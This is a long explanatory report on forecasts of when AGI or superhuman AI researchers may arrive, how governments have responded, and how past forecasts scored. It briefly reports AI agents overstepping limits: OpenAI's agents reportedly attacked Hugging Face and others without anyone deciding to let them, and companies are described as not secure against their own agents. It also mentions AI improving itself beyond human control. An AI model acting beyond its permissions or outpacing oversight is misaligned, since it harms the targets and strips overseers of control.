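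The recommendation included no date for AGI, although the case for a crash programme depends on one. The original Manhattan Project took about three years. If AGI is three years away, giving one project priority for chips and electricity could decide which country builds it first. If it is thirty years away, most of the money would be spent on chips that become obsolete long before they could help build it. The commission also offered little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI.

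Some senior officials in the next administration were familiar with forecasts that put these dates only a few years away. Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but he did not endorse its dates. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep developing it.

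In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading companies' models were similarly capable and none was pulling ahead. The similarity was fair evidence that no company was building a large lead in 2025, but it could not refute *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over coding only in early 2027.

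Congress chose something much cheaper than a Manhattan Project. In December 2025 it enacted U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act. The section gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee, with the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as its co-chairs. Its tasks include:

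- writing a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence"
- analysing forecasts of AI progress "across multiple time horizons"
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI
- working out how commanders could keep the ability to override AI.

The Deputy Secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's authority ends on 31 December 2027.

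Asking for several time horizons is sensible because the committee doesn't have to commit to a single year. The closing date is harder to defend. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now thinks likely, the committee will close just as its subject becomes urgent. If AGI comes in the 2030s or later, the committee will have closed years earlier. Congress also didn't define AGI, so the members will have to agree on what they are forecasting.

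### "Super intelligence" and the talks with China

American official statements have become harder to read as forecasts because the government now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI. President Donald Trump was using the term this way by September 2026, and the rest of the federal government followed. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasted this use with the phrase's original meaning. According to Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate.

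In the same month, the United States and China agreed to what Axios called a "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Given the new vocabulary, the name isn't evidence that either government expects AI to far exceed human ability soon.

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a promise is useful whenever AGI comes, so it is little evidence of when the two governments expect it.

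### China's targets

Chinese plans contain many dates, but these are targets for industry rather than forecasts of human-level AI. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set 2030 as the year by which China should be the world's main centre of AI innovation. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% penetration for new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, rising to more than 90% by 2030. It also set 2035 as the year by which China should have an "intelligent" economy and society.

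In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* but gave no date. Translators usually render the term as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which includes existing chatbots.

None of these three documents contains a deadline for AGI, which weakens the American commission's case for a race. They don't rule out a Chinese effort to build AGI, since companies such as DeepSeek openly aim for it and the government could support them without announcing it. But a country that wants AI agents in most workplaces by 2030 can pursue that target with ordinary improvements to existing models.

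### Von der Leyen's "next year"

In a speech at the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen used changing AI forecasts to argue for a more flexible EU budget (text published by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce). When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She said that the EU allocates 90% of its budget in advance and that the flexible part of the current budget was worth less than 4%.

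When the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a freedom of information request to find out where the new date came from, the Commission pointed to statements by Amodei, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*). On 10 November the council published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. The letter had 73 signatories on the first day (MLex, 2025, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*) and more than 200 a week later (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*).

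The signatories objected that the Commission had relied on marketing instead of scientific evidence. They were partly right, because Huang gains from early dates and has less inside knowledge of unreleased models than Amodei or Altman. But officials would also be wrong to ignore company leaders completely. The Commission's worse error was to use no sources besides them.

It also compared two different kinds of date. The 2050 figure looks like a median forecast from around 2020, when Cotra's median was 2052, while "next year" looks like one of Amodei's earliest realistic dates. Comparing one person's median with another's earliest date makes the change in forecasts look much bigger than it was. Nobody can settle whether AI came to "approach human reasoning" in 2026, because the phrase has no defined test.

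In reply to the letter, the Commission said that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, but that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes a spokesperson: "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." This position is better than the one in the speech, but the speech said "we expect", which normally introduces a prediction.

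Von der Leyen's budget argument does not depend on the predicted year being right. The median AGI forecast on Metaculus moved about forty years earlier in the five years after 2020, so a budget based on the 2020 forecast would have been badly out of date before it expired. A budget based on a 2025 forecast could be wrong in either direction. Unstable forecasts are a good reason to keep more of the money unallocated, even for someone who thinks AGI is decades away.

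Other Commission decisions depend more on how fast AI advances. Shrishak and Birhane point out that its AI Continent plan, from April 2025, also expects the next generation of models to bring a leap in capability. The plan includes up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI, for which the Commission wants to raise €20 billion. If the leap comes late, many of the chips in these centres will already be ageing.

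### British scenarios, then a warning

In October 2023 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They range from "AI disappoints", in which progress falls short of expectations, to one in which a system is so general that nobody can evaluate all its uses. The office intended them for testing policies, not as predictions. A minister could use them to check whether a plan would work under both slow and fast progress, but not to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

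By November 2026 the British government was much more worried about AI improving itself. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026), the state body that tests advanced models, warned that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and director of research, Nate Burnikell, wrote that they believed AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they "remain highly uncertain".

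According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, the letter's evidence included Anthropic's report that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The share doubled at least 4.7 times in those six months, or once every five or six weeks. Two more doublings would take it past 100%, so that pace could not have continued beyond mid-November. The figures show rapid change in 2026, but they cannot support a date for full automation, because the last tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first quarter.

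Burnham told a parliamentary committee the next day that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), this means a point where AI can improve itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. He gave no year and no probability. He did announce several actions:

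- a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair
- an attempt to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use
- new international standards, which the AI Security Institute would put forward before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

The government had also just added £500 million for cyber defence, testing advanced AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million.

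Britain will not chair a G20 leaders' meeting until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long. Based on the AI Futures Project's November forecast, a Superhuman AI Researcher could well exist before the leaders sign any agreement.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a time frame for a narrower threat, saying the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. Officials can plan for this far more easily than for a tipping point, because they know which power stations and hospitals to protect, and the work does not depend on whether AI ever automates its own development.

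### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about thirty countries, is the closest thing to a shared official view of how fast AI will progress. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed even about the coming months, with some expecting slow progress, some rapid and some extremely rapid. The second edition, in February 2026, said that progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

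Almost any outcome fits within that range. It is this wide partly because the text had to be agreed on, and it was also a fair summary of what experts believed in early 2026. But the range is hard to use without probabilities. A finance minister who hears that three speeds are plausible will want to know whether the fastest has a 2% or a 40% chance, because those chances justify very different amounts of spending.

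The 2025 edition is more useful on the choice governments then face, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act on little evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may have no time left to act.

### Preparing too early or too late

How likely an early date has to be before a government should prepare for it depends on the measure. Suppose a measure costs $C$, is worth $V$ even if advanced AI comes late, and prevents extra damage $S$ if it comes early. With $p$ as the probability of the early date, the expected benefit is $V + pS$, so the measure is worth its cost when

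$$p > \frac{C - V}{S}.$$

This example uses the British £700 million as $C$ and invented figures for the other values. The table shows how likely an early date must be for the spending to pay off.

| Extra damage prevented if AI comes early | No value if AI comes late | Worth £400 million even if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| £5 billion | 14% | 6% |
| £1 billion | 70% | 30% |

Someone who thinks an early date is 10% likely should support the spending in one of these four cases, and someone who thinks it is 40% likely should support it in three. How well the measure works matters as much as the date. Better cyber defences also stop human criminals, so $V$ is high and the spending is justified even if an early date is unlikely. A bunker of chips reserved for AGI would have a much lower $V$.

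The United States has already spent heavily in the expectation that machine intelligence would arrive soon, and was wrong about the timing. Japan began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers for AI, and the Pentagon's research agency responded with its Strategic Computing Initiative. In their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending at $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The programme never achieved machine intelligence, but it produced useful advances in computing.

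Money was the main loss in that case. A mistaken race today could do more harm, because one country's crash programme gives its rival a reason to start another, and both then have less time for safety work. The American response to Japan shows how easily this happens. Trying to build the AI first can bring the date forward, whereas preparing for it with better testing or cyber defence mostly does not. Officials who have seen one alarming date pass without incident will also trust the next forecast less and be slower to act on it, even if the evidence has improved.

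Governments that plan for a late date may not see the risk in doing so until the technology arrives early. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add such rules before the act came into force in August 2024. The delay did limited damage because they could still change the text and the models of the time were fairly weak. Lawmakers may not have a similar chance to catch up with AI that can improve itself.

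Lead times make this error more harmful. In the invented forecast from the start of this report, the milestone has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 and a 46% chance by the end of 2031. If a treaty takes three years and negotiations start at the end of 2026, it has a 30% chance of coming too late. Waiting two years for better evidence raises this to 46%. The wait might be worth it if the evidence would greatly improve the treaty, but a government should weigh that improvement against the added 16 percentage points of risk.

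On balance, planning only for a late date is the worse mistake when preparation is affordable and easy to reverse, as with outside testing, cyber defence and drafting emergency powers. The case for acting early is much weaker for measures that are expensive or hard to undo, such as an AGI crash programme or a permanent ban. Governments can prepare the means to carry out those measures and decide later whether to use them, much as company employees asked in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

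Leaving the decision until later works only if officials can tell when to make it. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quoted De Zoete and Burnikell's warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". A government that waits therefore needs early access to the companies' internal measurements. At present it would often depend on what the companies choose to disclose, as readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic did.

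## How the forecasts have scored so far

Nobody can yet score recent forecasts of superintelligence, because they put almost all of their probability on future years. Graders instead score shorter-term forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and the economy. Most forecasters underestimated how fast benchmark scores and revenue would rise, while several famous predictions about jobs and programming did not come true by their deadlines.

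### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, in which superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million. The tournament had 172 questions and 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on particular risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* reports on the 38 questions whose outcomes are now known. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened in AI.

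| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on every row. The four outcomes are largely due to language models improving faster than people expected. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

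The experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the AI experts may not have had much special insight. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress quickly.

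Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

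Open Philanthropy had already found that Metaculus users underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an earlier tournament with cash prizes.

### Forecasts for 2025

Near the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, began asking people for forecasts about 2025. Most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI, working with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, graded the median answers.

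| Question | Latest value when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
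| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but the FrontierMath one is less impressive than it looks, because the accurate forecasts came from people who had already seen most of the jump in scores. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 24% before the year ended. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3's score had already beaten the median forecast of everyone who answered before its results came out.

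Revenue was the largest miss. The $4.7 billion starting figure was partly out of date, since the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue grew 4.8-fold. Most economists would have thought these respondents too excited about AI, yet they expected only about half the actual revenue.

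Respondents also gave the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models in various areas. They said 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A standard way to grade such answers is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better:

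$$\frac{(1-0.6)^2 + (1-0.65)^2 + (1-0.3)^2}{3} \approx 0.26.$$

Someone who answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are too few to show much, but the respondents' knowledge of AI did not help them here.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates was very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

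### Todd's comparison

The broadest comparison so far is by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) graded several groups' forecasts for the 18 months to October, along with his own. He had been accused of believing company hype when he wrote in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he now thinks his forecasts were too slow.

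| Measure | Forecast for end of 2026 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

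Todd had forecast more progress on both benchmarks than most of the panel, so the typical member's forecasts were further off. Todd had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030.

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic, and their error was slight.

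The time-horizon forecasts show where some of the error came from. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the LEAP panel in spring 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. To grow from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in the roughly eight months left, the horizon would have to double every seven months, which was METR's long-run trend. At the faster pace METR had measured since 2023, it would have reached nearly six hours, close to Todd's forecast.

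Todd made the same kind of mistake elsewhere. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. If scores multiply at a steady rate, a model that goes from 2% to 4% is on course to go from 10% to 20% in the same time, not from 10% to 12%. (This has to stop as scores approach 100%.)

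Grading year-end forecasts in October is biased toward finding underestimates, because a forecast can be proved too low as soon as events pass it, but cannot be proved too high until the year ends. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies, for example, may turn out too high, but he could not yet mark it wrong. This bias cannot explain misses as large as the ones on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, but the ranking of the groups could still change somewhat when the remaining questions are resolved.

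### A Millennium problem by 2054

The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

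A median of 2054 leaves some room for an early result. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would mean about a 4% chance within the first 21 months. One such surprise could be bad luck, but there were also many smaller ones in the same direction.

Forecasters who knew AI well did little better. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

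The 28-year miss is a good reason to distrust the researchers' late dates for other work that machines can check, but a weaker reason to distrust their dates for surgery or plumbing. A computer can check a proof, so an AI can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Most jobs don't allow anything like this, so it would be premature to move every date in the survey forward by 28 years.

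### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it gives month-by-month figures for revenue, computing power and much else. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, graded it in early 2026. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated a pace for each measure, where 100% means that events are on the scenario's schedule and 50% means that they are moving half as fast. The overall figure was about 65%.

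To turn the pace into a date, one stretches the scenario's calendar. The scenario came out in April 2025, and its takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, starts about 21 months later and fills 2027. At 65% of the pace, the start comes after

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months},$$

or in December 2027, and the end comes in mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

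The 65% figure depends a lot on the averaging method. The authors averaged within each category first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. At 84%, the takeoff would start in May 2027.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in its scenario. Some of the improvement over its earlier estimate came from a change of method, because the group had dropped its older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of these was that the top score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by then. The best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

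Kokotajlo used the new pace as a separate check on his forecasts. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This assumes the pace stays constant, but the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up research far more than it had by August 2026.

Revenue has run ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Other predictions have done worse:

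- The public cares much less about AI than the scenario implied, at least by the poll question the authors chose. They call this their biggest error but wonder whether the question was a bad measure.
- In mid-2026 of the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The authors see no sign of this, though they were about right that Chinese models would be six months behind.
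- The leading company was supposed to be secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled staff. The authors think Anthropic and OpenAI are not yet secure against their own AI agents, so have not earned that rating.
- The scenario put the other American companies three to nine months behind the leader in late 2025. The real gap was more like zero to two months.

In the first grading, the pace for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was 17%. A critic took this as evidence that the scenario was far off course. One of the authors replied on the website Second Thoughts that the number was so low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, the starting point, and had compared the new estimate with the old prediction.

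In November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, a closely related measure had gone from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. Progress may really have sped up that much, but both grades depend on estimates of something nobody can measure well, and all the doubts about METR's 80% figure also apply to the November grade. The revenue and benchmark grades are more trustworthy.

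### Dates that came too early

On 10 March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That had not happened by September. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) found that he made similar predictions in October 2025 and January 2026, each for about six months ahead. He had not specified whose code he meant, which matters because AI companies use their own tools far more than most firms do. By October 2026 AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind.

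*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, lists that forecast as failed. Of the eleven forecasts it tracks, five had been settled by September 2026, and only one of those had come true.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI outperforms radiologists by about 2021, so hospitals should stop training them | Missed |
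| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Missed |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet with Paul Christiano | AI wins gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | Correct |

The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, to about 36,000, and there is still a shortage. Hinton's forecast was about both the technology and the job, and the growth in headcount refutes only the part about the job, because reading scans is just some of what a radiologist does.

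One in five is a poor record, but the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, provides a broader sample. Of its 69 graded forecasts, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Even these results are hard to interpret without a stated probability for each forecast, because forecasters can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions.

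Another early date is still open. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates two more as open and two as too early to grade.

Company leaders and their critics have also disagreed about growth and jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute describes leaders as forecasting a near future in which AI replaces whole classes of jobs and greatly speeds up economic growth. Todd finds no large effect on employment or GDP so far, as most forecasters had expected, so on this question they have been more accurate than the leaders. The lack of a large effect is consistent with the revenue figures, because $100 billion a year is only about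 a third of one per cent of the American economy.

Todd thinks leaders' forecasts were only slightly too early. He suggests that when they predict something in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. By that rule, Amodei's coding forecast should have come true by September 2026, and inside the AI companies it arguably did. The rule is harder to apply to longer forecasts. In February 2026, Altman thought early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. If delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, that means 2028 to 2032, but if they are never more than a year, it means 2028 or 2029. Too few of leaders' long-range forecasts have been settled to tell which is right.

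Some criticism of the leaders is unfair. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, Todd's March 2025 article, found it suspicious that Amodei said "2-3 years" in August 2023 and was still saying it 20 months later, but the two forecasts were for different things. The first was for AI that could pass as a well-educated person for an hour of conversation, which models could probably do on time. The second was for "powerful AI", a much harder target. Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is a better test and is about to come due. It will likely miss, because METR found in November that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training.

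### From near questions to the final date

Accurate short-term forecasts are evidence for a long-term forecast only if people with different long-term forecasts also made different short-term ones, and often they did not. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast they will rise. If scores on FrontierMath reach 94% on schedule, neither has to change his mind. Epoch AI also points out that RE-Bench's tidy tasks with quick feedback are unlike research on a codebase of millions of lines.

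The Forecasting Research Institute used the 2022 tournament for a more direct test. It compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The views of the most accurate quarter of participants did not differ noticeably from those of the least accurate quarter. The estimates were of risk rather than dates for AGI, and only some of the settled questions were about AI, so accuracy on AI questions could still be related to the AGI dates people forecast, though nobody has shown that it is.

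Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on long-run forecasts is slow and that good short-run proxies for them are hard to find. Using AI as the forecaster does not solve this problem. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems now match or beat the best people at traditional forecasting questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still have to learn how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question.

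The results of near-term forecasts should still change some dates. Anyone who gave a late date because they expected progress to slow soon, or AI to be unable to produce original mathematics, has lost a reason for it and should now give an earlier one. Superforecasters seem to have moved their dates earlier. The same commenter on Todd's article cited a survey in which their median for AGI was 2081, whereas in spring 2026 the LEAP superforecasters gave 2047, assuming it happens this century. The definitions differ, so a change of mind doesn't explain the whole gap.

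Benchmark results are nearly irrelevant to someone who thinks the obstacle is robotics, or data that no company has collected. Better evidence would be how often AI finishes messy work without help, and whether employment and output start to change. Those are the measures on which the cautious forecasters have done best so far.

The next batch of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the result will come about three years too late to help people decide which forecasters to believe.

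## The case against naming a year

Some critics would object to AGI forecasts even if every forecaster had an excellent record. They argue that AGI is not the kind of event that has a date, and that naming a single year implies more precision than anyone has. They also argue that publishing a date can change what happens, and that a missed date discredits the warning that came with it.

### AGI as no milestone

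In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a real milestone because everyone could see the explosion and it changed the war and world politics almost at once. They argue that AGI would be neither visible nor immediately important.

They think nobody could see it arrive because every kind of definition fails:

- Some definitions rest on effects, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. These describe the world as much as the AI. Whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people.
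- Others rest on what happens inside the system, such as whether it understands causes. Researchers can rarely observe this, and a system can pass a substitute such as the Turing test without it.
- Most rest on benchmark scores, which encourage companies to build systems that beat the benchmark without being useful.

What counts as "most economically valuable work" also changes, because when AI takes over a task, the task gets cheap and people move to other work. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. They call a Manhattan Project for AGI misguided partly because nobody could tell when it had succeeded.

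This is a good criticism of the word "AGI", but it is weaker against narrower milestones. The test for an Automated Coder is whether an AI company would rather lose its human programmers or its coding AIs, and the company's managers can answer that without waiting for the rest of the economy. Forecasters can also keep the standard fixed, as the Forecasting Research Institute did by comparing AI with professionals as of 2025. A gradual change can have a useful date too. We can learn a lot about America's progress from the year in which half of its homes first had electricity, even though nothing special happened that year.

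The vagueness of a threshold matters less when progress is fast. Suppose two people's ideas of AGI are five doublings of the time horizon apart. Their dates differ by 35 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but by only 20 months if it doubles every four months.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that AI might speed up its own development without limit, which could make some of its effects sudden, and they want early-warning systems for this. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability. But it does define a Superhuman AI Researcher, the milestone the AI Futures Project now expects in 2027.

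### AI as normal technology

Their claim that AGI would have no immediate impact comes from a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). AI changes the economy only when people adopt it, and adoption requires useful products, trained staff, reorganised companies and new laws. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take decades too, whenever AGI arrives. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss another cause of delay. A travel-booking agent has to learn from its failures in real use, which takes time, and customers may not want it to practise on their trips.

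Historical evidence supports their view. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity in American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. The best reply is that AI, unlike electricity, could help companies adopt it. An AI as capable as a good employee could learn a company's procedures and write software the company lacks. People also adopt software faster than machinery, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

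The evidence so far fits both views. AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold a year, but employment and output have hardly changed. Neither fact is much evidence about AI that can do nearly all office work, because nobody has it yet.

Slow adoption is a good reason not to treat a date for AGI as a date for mass unemployment. It is much less reassuring about safety, since an AI that can break into computer systems is dangerous before most companies have found a use for it. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that capability is different from power, and that people can choose how much power to give an AI. The distinction is right, but people have to make that choice well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and others though nobody had decided to let them.

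### The claim that AGI has arrived

In early 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists. According to Johnson's account for the university, they say general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They argue that a machine doesn't need to know everything or do every mental task, since no person can. It also doesn't need a body or to work like a brain.

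They then grade the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The four conclude that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we require no more than this of people.

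Their critics mostly accept the test results and reject the inference:

- Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that benchmark performance is different from flexibility in the real world, which he considers the historical meaning of AGI.
- Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do. For language models we do have one, because we know that training optimises them to predict the next token.
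- Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind is a matter of how a system behaves or functions.
- *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, complains that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same.

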